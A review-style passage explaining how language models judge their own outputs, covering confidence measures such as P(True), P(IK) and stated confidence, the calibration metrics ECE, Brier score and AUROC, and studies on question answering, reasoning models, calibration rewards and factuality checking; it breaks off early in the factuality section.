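# Language models judging their own outputs: evidence from question answering, factuality checking, tool use and alignment

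## What it means for a model to judge its own output, and how the judgement is scored

Self-evaluation means asking a language model to judge its own output. Language models are neural networks that continue text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. A developer might ask a model whether its answer to a history question is true, how sure it is on a scale from 0 to 100, or which of its two drafts is better. The developer can then use the judgement to decide whether to show the user the answer, whether the model should consult a search engine first, or which outputs to use as good examples in the next round of training.

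Self-evaluation is attractive because a second request to the model takes only a moment, whereas checking an answer against the world takes a person, a reference work or a working test. But whatever led the model to a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study from the AI company Anthropic, expected self-evaluation to be hard because a model may be overconfident about its own samples.

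### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete. The same question can get different answers because the draws can differ, and each token drawn changes the probabilities of those after it.

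A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature 1, the program draws tokens according to the model's unadjusted probabilities. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer, but often it doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". They differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size varies with the load. Batch size affects the order in which the machine adds up rounded numbers, which can change the sums slightly and so change which token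 is chosen when the probabilities are close. A model's verdict on an answer is generated the same way, so it too can change from one run to the next.

### Five forms of self-evaluation

The most direct way to get a verdict is to ask a True/False question. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question again ("Who was the first president of the United States?") with its own reply beneath it as the proposed answer, and offered two options, (A) True and (B) False. The probability that the model assigned to (A) is P(True), its probability that this particular answer is correct. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) also describes a version that needs no access to probabilities, which repeats the question many times and takes the share of runs that return "True". A related measure is P(IK), short for "I know", which is the predicted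 probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before any answer exists. P(IK) therefore doesn't strictly judge an output, but it still concerns the model's own success.

A model can also state its confidence in writing. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model its full response and asks for a number from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) instead offers seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and assigns them evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. Stated confidence is easy to collect from any chatbot because it requires only text, but the numbers may carry little information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for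 a percentage, give one near the maximum over 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

The probability of the answer's own tokens differs from both P(True) and stated confidence, and a researcher can compute it without asking the model about the answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) counts it as a measure of confidence alongside stated confidence, and it is a natural baseline. But it depends on wording as well as truth. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both correct, so the probability is split between them. It also depends on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it. Across five open models, the average token score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

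Researchers can judge an answer without asking the model whether it is correct. They ask the same question several times and place more trust in an answer that recurs. This agreement measures how stable an answer is, and a stable answer can be wrong. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, how many full stops there are in the string ".!..!..!" and got the answers 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4. A majority vote would return 3, but the string contains five. Agreement is harder to measure for longer answers, because two sentences can differ in every word and mean the same thing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one solution, semantic entropy, which groups answers that imply one another and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups.

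The remaining forms are the written critique and the ranking. In a critique, the model explains what is wrong with its answer, often followed by a corrected version. A critique can locate an error, which a number alone cannot, but it is awkward to score because somebody has to decide whether the criticism is sound. A ranking puts several candidate outputs in order but doesn't show how good any of them are, so the top-ranked answer may still be bad. Liang and colleagues list both among the signals that a model can use to improve its responses, together with external signals such as the results of running a program. External signals are not self-evaluation because they come from outside the model.

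Rankings matter a good deal for preference training, in which developers train a model on pairs of outputs, one marked as better, so that the model becomes more likely to produce outputs like the better one. The marks can come from people or from the model's own rankings. In the second case, self-evaluation supplies the training signal.

### Scoring the judgement

Scoring a model's confidence requires knowing which answers were right, and the model cannot supply that information. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, treats calibration as an exception among its examples because calibration requires an outside source of truth.

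Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.7 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch, and the best score is zero. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

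The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model gives it confidence q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). This is smallest when q equals p, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule, and developers can use one to train a model to state its confidence.

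AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that every right answer got a higher confidence than every wrong one.

An invented example with five answers shows how the measures differ. The last two columns repeat the calculation with every confidence cut in half.

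| Answer | Outcome | Confidence | Squared error | Half the confidence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.3025 |
| 2 | right | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 4 | right | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Mean | 0.6 right | 0.6 | 0.172 | 0.30 | 0.283 |

The Brier score is 0.172. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in five of them (the exception is answer 4 against answer 3), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every confidence keeps the order, so the AUROC stays at 5/6, but the Brier score worsens to 0.283, which is worse than the score from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. Conversely, a model that gave all five answers a confidence of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated on this set,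 since three of the five are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Ranking and calibration are separate abilities, so a study that reports only one doesn't show how well the model does on the other.

The same five answers show that ECE depends on how predictions are binned. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is 0. With ten bins of equal width, each answer falls in its own bin and the ECE is 0.36. Five answers are far too few for ten bins, and the choice matters less on sets of realistic size. When Kim and Kang tried several ways of estimating ECE, their comparison between stated and token confidence changed by at most 0.027. Figures from different papers are still hard to compare because conventions differ. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin and counted only the model's top choice on multiple-choice questions, while Sanz-Guerrero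 and colleagues used bins of equal width and counted all four options.

In selective answering, the system gives only the answers whose confidence passes a threshold and withholds the rest. With a threshold of 0.7, it would give answers 1 and 2 from the table, both right, and withhold the other three. With a threshold of 0.5, it would also give answer 3, and accuracy would drop to two in three. If the confidence scores were halved, the system would give no answers at a threshold of 0.5, although the ranking would be as good as before. A threshold set under one set of conditions may therefore not suit another. Because token scores changed so much with the prompt, Kim and Kang advise setting the threshold in the context where the system will use the score.

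### Which judges count as the same model

If somebody copies a model's answer into a new conversation and asks an identical copy of the model whether the answer is correct, this is self-evaluation by the definition above, because the same model, with the same weights (the numbers that training fixed), is judging the answer. But nothing in the new conversation may indicate where the answer came from. Kadavath and colleagues point out that language models typically have no explicit way to distinguish tokens they generated from tokens that a third party supplied.

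The chat format gives a model a hint about who wrote an answer, because it marks which turns belong to the user and which to the assistant. To measure the effect of this hint, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects, and placed an identical answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. Six open models were more confident in the answer when it was in the assistant's turn, by 0.158 on average with P(True) and 0.268 with verbal phrases. GPT-5.2, a proprietary OpenAI model, showed the same tendency, which the researchers call an "ownership bias". On MMLU, though, they tried all four options in turn, so most of the "own" answers were ones that the model would not have picked. They varied the apparent author, and for the percentage method they also changed the wording slightly ("your answer" against "the answer"). *How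 Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports a related result: a model tended to stick with its earlier answer, but not when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. The same model can therefore judge an answer differently depending on who appears to have written it, so researchers studying self-evaluation have to specify how they presented the answer.

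It is harder to say whether a model is judging itself when developers have fine-tuned the judge from the same base model. A base model is the network after its first and longest stage of training, on large amounts of text; fine-tuning is further training for a particular purpose. Two models with the same base can judge their answers differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, using the same plain prompt. Accuracy on MMLU differed by only about two points (67.7% and 69.8%), but the ECE was 0.04 for the base version and 0.24 for the chat version. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned a judge for P(IK) by adding a new output to the network and training all of it to predict which questions the original model would get right. This is self-evaluation only in a loose sense, and they concede that such a judge might learn how hard questions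 are in general rather than anything specific to the model.

Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from the model's internal activations, without changing the model's weights. Activations are the numbers that the network computes on its way to an output. The probe lets researchers extract information that the model itself may not use when it states a confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites some evidence of such a gap from Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence lie along unrelated directions in the network.

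The term "self-evaluation" fits least well when the judge was trained on labels from people or a stronger model. If the judge is a separate fine-tuned copy, its verdicts on the original model's outputs are not strictly self-evaluation, however much of the network the two share. If the same trained model writes and judges, the definition applies, but good verdicts may owe more to the labellers than to anything the model could have worked out alone. This applies to most chatbots to some degree, because their developers trained them on human preferences. The P(IK) labels were also outside information, since someone had to check the answers, but unlike general quality labels, they recorded one particular model's successes and failures.

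Studies of self-evaluation address a common question with three parts: whether the judgement is accurate, whether acting on it improves answers or training, and whether it draws on privileged knowledge, meaning information about the model's own correctness that an outside judge could not recover from the same question and answer. A good result on one part does not settle the others.

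## Question answering: checking a model's confidence against known answers

The simplest way to test a model's judgement of its own answers is to ask questions that come with an answer key. Researchers record the model's answer and its confidence, mark the answer against the key, and check how well the confidence predicted whether the answer was correct. Kadavath and colleagues did this on a large scale in 2022. Later researchers changed how models express their confidence, then began training models to express it better.

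### Asking whether an answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues tested four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All but one short experiment used base models, which had not been trained as assistants. They started with multiple-choice questions and measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it gave the answer letters (A), (B) and so on. The largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of tests, and calibration generally improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

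But a model can do well at multiple choice by comparing the options, without judging whether any one of them is correct. To check this, the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 worked examples didn't help.

Asking the model about one answer at a time worked better than giving it a list. The True/False prompt used to measure P(True) ends with "The proposed answer is:", so the next token is the model's verdict. When the proposed answers came from existing tests, half of them right and half wrong, the largest model was well calibrated except near probabilities of 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

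The researchers then used the same prompt to have each model judge its own answers to questions from five sources: TriviaQA (trivia), LAMBADA (guessing a missing word in a passage), arithmetic problems, GSM8k (school math word problems) and HumanEval (short Python programs). This is harder than judging answers from a test, because a model's own mistakes are answers it already gave enough probability to produce. The models also judged one another's answers, and models of every size were better at telling right from wrong when the answers came from smaller models.

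The largest model gave its right answers noticeably higher P(True) than its wrong ones, but the values were poorly calibrated. They were typically close to 0.5, and on arithmetic almost all were above it. Kadavath and colleagues call this condition zero-shot, meaning without examples, although the prompt contained six fixed examples that the team had written. Calibration became reasonable when they replaced these with 20 examples from the same dataset as the question. The new examples improved AUROC much less, so they mainly corrected the scale of the values. A developer who wants usable P(True) values from such a model therefore needs some answers from the same task, marked right or wrong.

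In another version, the prompt listed five of the model's own samples before the model judged one of them. For a question about the third US president, for example, the list might be James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, and the model would have to judge whether "James Monroe" was right. This clearly improved judgments on trivia, arithmetic and missing words, but helped less with mathematics solutions and programs. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that it helps a model to consider other possibilities. The repetition of "Thomas Jefferson" is also a clue, so the method relies partly on agreement among samples.

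The models' verdicts were good enough to act on. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than answers in general, and the gap widened as the models grew. The researchers concluded that checking improves faster than answering as models become more capable. The Brier scores don't show this clearly, because the small models got nearly everything wrong on the hard tasks, and a model that is nearly always wrong can score well by calling every answer false.

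The short experiment with an assistant tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers reward a model for replies that people prefer. Its probabilities were badly calibrated because this training pushes probability towards whichever reply earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired the calibration on three tests. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even without changing which option ranks first. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 lowers a probability of 0.99 to about 0.86. The researchers warned that heavier RLHF training might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

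### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict P(IK), its chance of getting a question right. They had it answer each question 30 times at temperature 1 and marked every answer. If 20 were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" into the training data, which teaches the model to predict about 0.67. They had also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but early results showed no major gains and they settled on a separate numerical output.

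One version trained on trivia alone, and another trained on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python programs. Neither trained on GSM8k. The table gives the results for the largest model.

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
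| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The version trained on trivia was very good at ranking arithmetic questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but its probabilities were inaccurate, with a Brier score more than four times that of the version trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA its ranking was little better than chance, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5, because it gave every question a low confidence score. The GSM8k row is the best test of whether varied training helps on a new task. Ranking improved there, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

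P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the models had been trained to predict it from questions alone. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. Relevant articles also raised the average P(IK) on TriviaQA, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

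Hints for mathematics problems had a similar effect. P(IK) generally rose as the researchers revealed more of a correct solution, and fell when the hint belonged to a different problem. Hints that led to a wrong answer also raised P(IK), though less than good hints did. So P(IK) tracked whether the prompt seemed to contain what the model needed to answer, which isn't always the same as whether the model would answer correctly.

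A high score doesn't always indicate knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans, an AI researcher, with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". Around three in four numbers in that range are composite, so a model that picked a number from it at random would get a P(IK) label of about 0.75.

### Choosing which longer answers to give

Token probabilities don't combine into a good confidence score for an answer of a sentence or more. Multiplying them penalises long answers, and averaging them still measures the wording as well as the content. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by turning the judgement into a choice of one token. They wanted the model to answer selectively, with "I don't know" replacing each withheld answer.

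The model first writes four answers to each question, and duplicates are removed. In the first method, the model sees the answers as a lettered list and picks one, and the probability of that letter is the score. This works poorly when two answers are right, because they split the probability, and when all of them are wrong, because the model must still pick one. The second method shows the model one answer at a time, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, much like P(True). A hybrid uses the list to pick an answer and the yes/no question to score it. The fullest version of the hybrid adds "none of the above" to the list and subtracts the probability of that option from the probability of "Yes" to get the final score.

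The researchers tested PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They also had PaLM-2 summarise Reddit posts. The table shows AUROC. Two methods have no GPT-3 result because they need probabilities that OpenAI's interface didn't return.

| Score | PaLM-2, TruthfulQA | GPT-3, TruthfulQA | PaLM-2, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
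| The same, averaged over its length | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Choice from a list | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Choice from a list with "none of the above" | 0.73 | – | 0.50 |
| Yes/no question | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Yes/no question, other answers shown | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Hybrid | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Hybrid with "none of the above" | 0.75 | – | 0.52 |

Self-evaluation gave PaLM-2 a large gain on TruthfulQA. When answers were scored by the probability of the whole answer, wrong ones tended to score higher than right ones, while the best self-evaluation score reached 0.75. The option that had hurt the performance of Anthropic's models helped here because Ren and colleagues used its probability as a warning sign and never chose it as the final answer. Showing the other answers, which had helped in the Anthropic study, lowered the yes/no score on these questions.

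The other two columns give little support for self-evaluation as a filter. GPT-3 on TruthfulQA and PaLM-2 on summaries both stayed close to 0.5 with every method. Poor marking may partly explain the summary result, because there was no answer key and the researchers instead used a model of human preferences that agrees with people only 71% of the time. On TruthfulQA they used an automatic judge with 90 to 95% agreement, so poor marking is unlikely to explain the GPT-3 result. Each method also picks its own answer from the candidates, so the rows don't compare confidence in exactly the same answers.

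### Confidence in words

P(True) and the scores based on letters require access to token probabilities, which many companies don't provide. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to write its confidence after its answer, as a number such as "61%" or a word such as "medium". They used 21 kinds of arithmetic task, from addition to naming a prime number below a given limit. GPT-3's abilities on these tasks differ greatly from a person's, so it couldn't succeed by copying how sure people usually sound.

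Lin and colleagues divided the tasks into narrow types, measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type, and used that figure as the training label for every answer of that type, whether or not the answer was right. A correct answer to 10 × 10 might get a low label, because GPT-3 usually failed at multiplying two-digit numbers. The researchers acknowledge that these labels are imperfect. The labels also limit what the experiment can show about self-knowledge, since a model can match them perfectly by recognising the type of question and ignoring its own answer.

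After GPT-3 was trained on about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples, its stated confidence transferred to only one of two new kinds of question. On questions with several acceptable answers, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.341 for a constant guess based on the training set and 0.374 for the probability GPT-3 assigned to its answer. On multiplication and division, stated confidence scored 0.155, no better than the constant guess (0.153) and clearly worse than the answer's probability (0.104). Even on the questions with several acceptable answers, stated confidence was too low, because GPT-3 answered far more of them correctly than it had in training.

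By 2023 researchers were asking the same question about chatbots, which could already state a confidence without special training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues compared several ways of getting a confidence from ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and the open model Llama 2 in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). They lacked token probabilities for most of these models, so they estimated the probability of an answer by sampling ten times and taking the share of samples that agreed with the most common answer.

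For ChatGPT on TriviaQA, the sampled probability had an ECE of 0.140 and P(True), also estimated by sampling, had 0.164. Simply asking for a probability along with the answer gave 0.068. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, asking for one guess brought only a small gain (0.234 against 0.256), but asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced the error to 0.065. The researchers compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Asking the model to reason step by step first did not improve its stated confidence. (Their definition of ECE mentions squared gaps, so the figures are best compared with one another and not with those of other papers.)

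Stated confidence mostly improved calibration. Tian and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes as a system withholds its least confident answers. On TriviaQA, switching from the sampled probability to a stated one raised ChatGPT's score only from 0.869 to 0.879 and lowered Llama 2's from 0.865 to 0.793. A developer who only wanted to filter answers would therefore have gained little with ChatGPT and had worse results with Llama 2. All the models remained badly calibrated on TruthfulQA, where ChatGPT's ECE was 0.389 with one guess and 0.203 with four. A warning would be most useful on these questions because they are where the model is most likely to repeat a popular error.

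### Whether reasoning models judge themselves better

Reasoning models, usually trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, write out a long chain of working before they answer. This working can expose doubts or contradictions, which could make their final confidence more informative, and in some respects it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence correlated more strongly with the chance of being right in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. Reasoning models also used finer gradations, with multiples of five making up 61.1% of their confidence figures, against 91.4% for the chat models.

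*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares stated confidence with a score based on token probabilities in four reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2 Think. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better in four of seven comparisons. In non-reasoning models, the token-based score had always done better. The likely reason is that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its working. Once the model has written "so the answer must be 12", the token "12" is almost certain to appear in its final answer, even if the earlier working was uncertain.

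But the same paper found that a model's stated confidence tracks how firmly it has settled on an answer more closely than whether the answer is right, even in reasoning models. A long argument can strengthen a model's commitment to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that larger reasoning budgets cause overconfidence, and warns that a model's stated confidence may reflect the fluency of its preceding argument. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a similar result from Lacombe and colleagues, in which accuracy fell sharply as the budget grew while confidence stayed high.

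Some of this effect comes from the wording of the model's reasoning. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) split the reasoning into short word sequences and looked for those associated with high confidence in wrong answers. Certain expressions tended to inflate confidence. Models also often ended with high confidence after writing that they could hardly decide between two options or lacked the information to answer.

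These results are compatible with the stronger correlation, because confidence can rank answers better and still be too high. A model's measured calibration also depends a good deal on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* included a task that allowed answers a margin of error in years. With a margin of 20 years, the models were underconfident, reporting 80.5% confidence when they were right 92.0% of the time. As the margin shrank and the task got harder, their confidence didn't fall as fast as their accuracy, and they moved towards overconfidence.

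The evidence on abstaining is less encouraging. The literature review in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) used AbstentionBench to test whether models decline questions that have no answer, and found that training for reasoning often made models worse at declining. It also reports that Mei and colleagues (2025) found that deeper reasoning can increase overconfidence, but that asking a model to look back over its reasoning can improve calibration. Damani and colleagues say that reasoning models tend to be worse calibrated and to make up more than their base models, citing, among other work, the system card (a developer's safety and performance report) for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models of 2025.

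When a model reasons before answering, researchers also need to specify when it gives its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) asks the model for one confidence estimate before it reasons and another after. The first, like P(IK), estimates whether the model can solve the question, and is trained against its success over a group of attempts. The second, like P(True), estimates whether this particular answer is right, and is trained against the outcome of that single attempt. The difference between the two shows how much the reasoning changed the model's confidence on each question.

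### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues attribute reasoning models' overconfidence to the reward used in training. Ordinarily, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so a lucky guess scores as high as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance scores no higher than a mistake. They kept this reward but subtracted the squared error of the model's stated confidence. If the model states confidence q, a right answer now scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q².

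If the penalty were the whole reward, a model could do best by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. With the combined reward, an answer that has a chance p of being right and a stated confidence q receives p² − (q − p)² on average. For any given answer, this is largest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its confidence accurately. The average reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right receives 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong one receives 0.

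The Brier score works here partly because it is bounded. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty for confident mistakes has no limit. If it were combined with the same reward for correctness, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would score about −0.07 on average. The model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which would score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a version of their result holds for any bounded proper scoring rule.

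They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model should have low confidence in many of its answers. They also tested the model on six other benchmarks covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and science.

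| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: AUROC | Other tests: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to give the confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

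After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence carried no information. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.37, equal to its error rate, which is the score a model gets by always claiming complete certainty. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 only because the model was right more often. On the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration error rose.

The calibration reward reduced calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. To find out why, Damani and colleagues removed the part of the prompt that asks the model to analyse its uncertainty, and the error rose only to 0.09. When they gave the same prompt to the ordinarily trained model, its error was still 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. When the model answered a question several times, weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence was also more accurate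 than a plain majority vote.

But an average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large, and this is the error that matters for a chatbot whose users may ask about anything. Damani and colleagues also added up the confidence that the model gave to mutually exclusive answers to the same question. The total should not exceed 1, but outside HotpotQA it often did. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens ranked answers slightly better than the trained model's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.72 versus 0.69), despite being badly calibrated.

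Later papers try to fix weaknesses in this kind of training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model sometimes produces, so a model that almost always writes "95%" is rarely rewarded for writing "40%". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this obstacle and adds an earlier training stage, with targets taken from the model's own attempts, so that the model starts reinforcement learning with a wider spread of confidence. The paper reports better calibration and better separation of right from wrong answers across 16 benchmarks. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the correctness reward and the Brier penalty but also uses the confidence that the model states during its reasoning. Both methods still need an answer key during training.

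### Forecasting a judge's score

Most requests to a chatbot, such as for a cover letter or advice about a difficult colleague, have no answer key, so developers often use a second language model to rate the replies. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can predict the rating its own reply will get. The researchers had Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open base model, write a reply and then score it from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored the same reply, and the researchers measured how closely the two sets of scores agreed.

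They call this agreement "calibration", but it differs from calibration against an answer key. Their measure is (1 − error/9)², where the error is the average gap between the model's scores and the judge's. With only a few examples in its prompt, the base model reached 0.63 on one set of prompts, which corresponds to a gap of a little under two points if the error was the same on every reply. The judge's score was among the model's five most probable scores 77% of the time, compared with 50% for picking five of the ten digits at random.

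Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the ability is largely present before any special training. However, the random baseline is easy to beat. They note that judges give mostly middling scores, so a model could do much better than 50% by predicting a middling score for every reply, regardless of its content. Comparing it with a baseline that predicts the judge's usual scores would better test the base model's ability.

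Their training method needs only 160 different prompts, each used 15 times. In one phase, reinforcement learning rewards the model for getting good ratings and for predicting them. In the other, the researchers replace the model's scores with the judge's and train it directly on only those score tokens, not on the reply. They select examples from across the range of scores so that the model can't succeed by always guessing a middle score.

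Agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.73. A version of the calibration reward from Damani and colleagues, adapted to a judge's scores, reached 0.68 with about 5,000 prompts. The improvement persisted when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which were not used in training, rated the replies, so the model had learned more than how one judge scores replies. The improvement also appeared with a Llama model. But the researchers ran each condition only once and didn't compare the predictions with human ratings.

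Predicting a judge's score is useful for tasks such as choosing the best of several drafts or passing a hard request to a stronger model, but it isn't the same as knowing whether a reply is true. Suppose the model writes a fluent but false account of a court case, and GPT-5.4 misses the errors and gives it 8 for correctness. The model gets full marks for predicting an 8 and would lose marks for predicting the 2 that the account deserved. Agreement with Claude and Gemini reduces the worry about one judge's peculiarities, but it doesn't help when all three make the same mistake.

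### What an answer key leaves open

An answer key shows whether a model's confidence was justified only on the questions it covers. Experiments on transfer give good reason for caution about other questions. P(IK) failed on LAMBADA after training on trivia, GPT-3's stated confidence did no better than a constant on multiplication, and the calibration reward left a large error on unfamiliar tests. The researchers found these failures because they also had answer keys for the new tasks. Economic forecasts and open problems in mathematics don't yet have known answers to check against.

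The answer key also reflects what people believe. Kadavath and colleagues point out that their analysis doesn't distinguish the truth from what humans say, since base models learn by imitating human writing. A model might give high confidence to a statement because it is true or because people often repeat it, and on most trivia questions the true answer is also the one people repeat. TruthfulQA deliberately separates the two, and stated confidence did badly there.

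Good performance also doesn't show that a model is drawing on knowledge of itself, since a judge that had never seen the model could predict many of its successes from how hard the questions are. Lin and colleagues' labels reward this kind of prediction. The rodeo result doesn't show self-knowledge either, because any reader who saw the Wikipedia article would also expect the model to do better with it. Kadavath and colleagues looked for information specific to one model by comparing two models' P(IK) on questions that only one of them got right, and found a difference of about six percentage points.

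## Factuality checking: comparing a statement with the model's other answers

Researchers have tried to find hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or have no basis) in text without an answer key, such as a short biography. They send the model the same request several times and check whether the replies agree.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates the premise with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability, because its training text probably mentioned Messi many times. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the model picks one more or less at random and may pick another next time. A fact the model has learned should therefore recur from sample to sample, while an invented detail should change.

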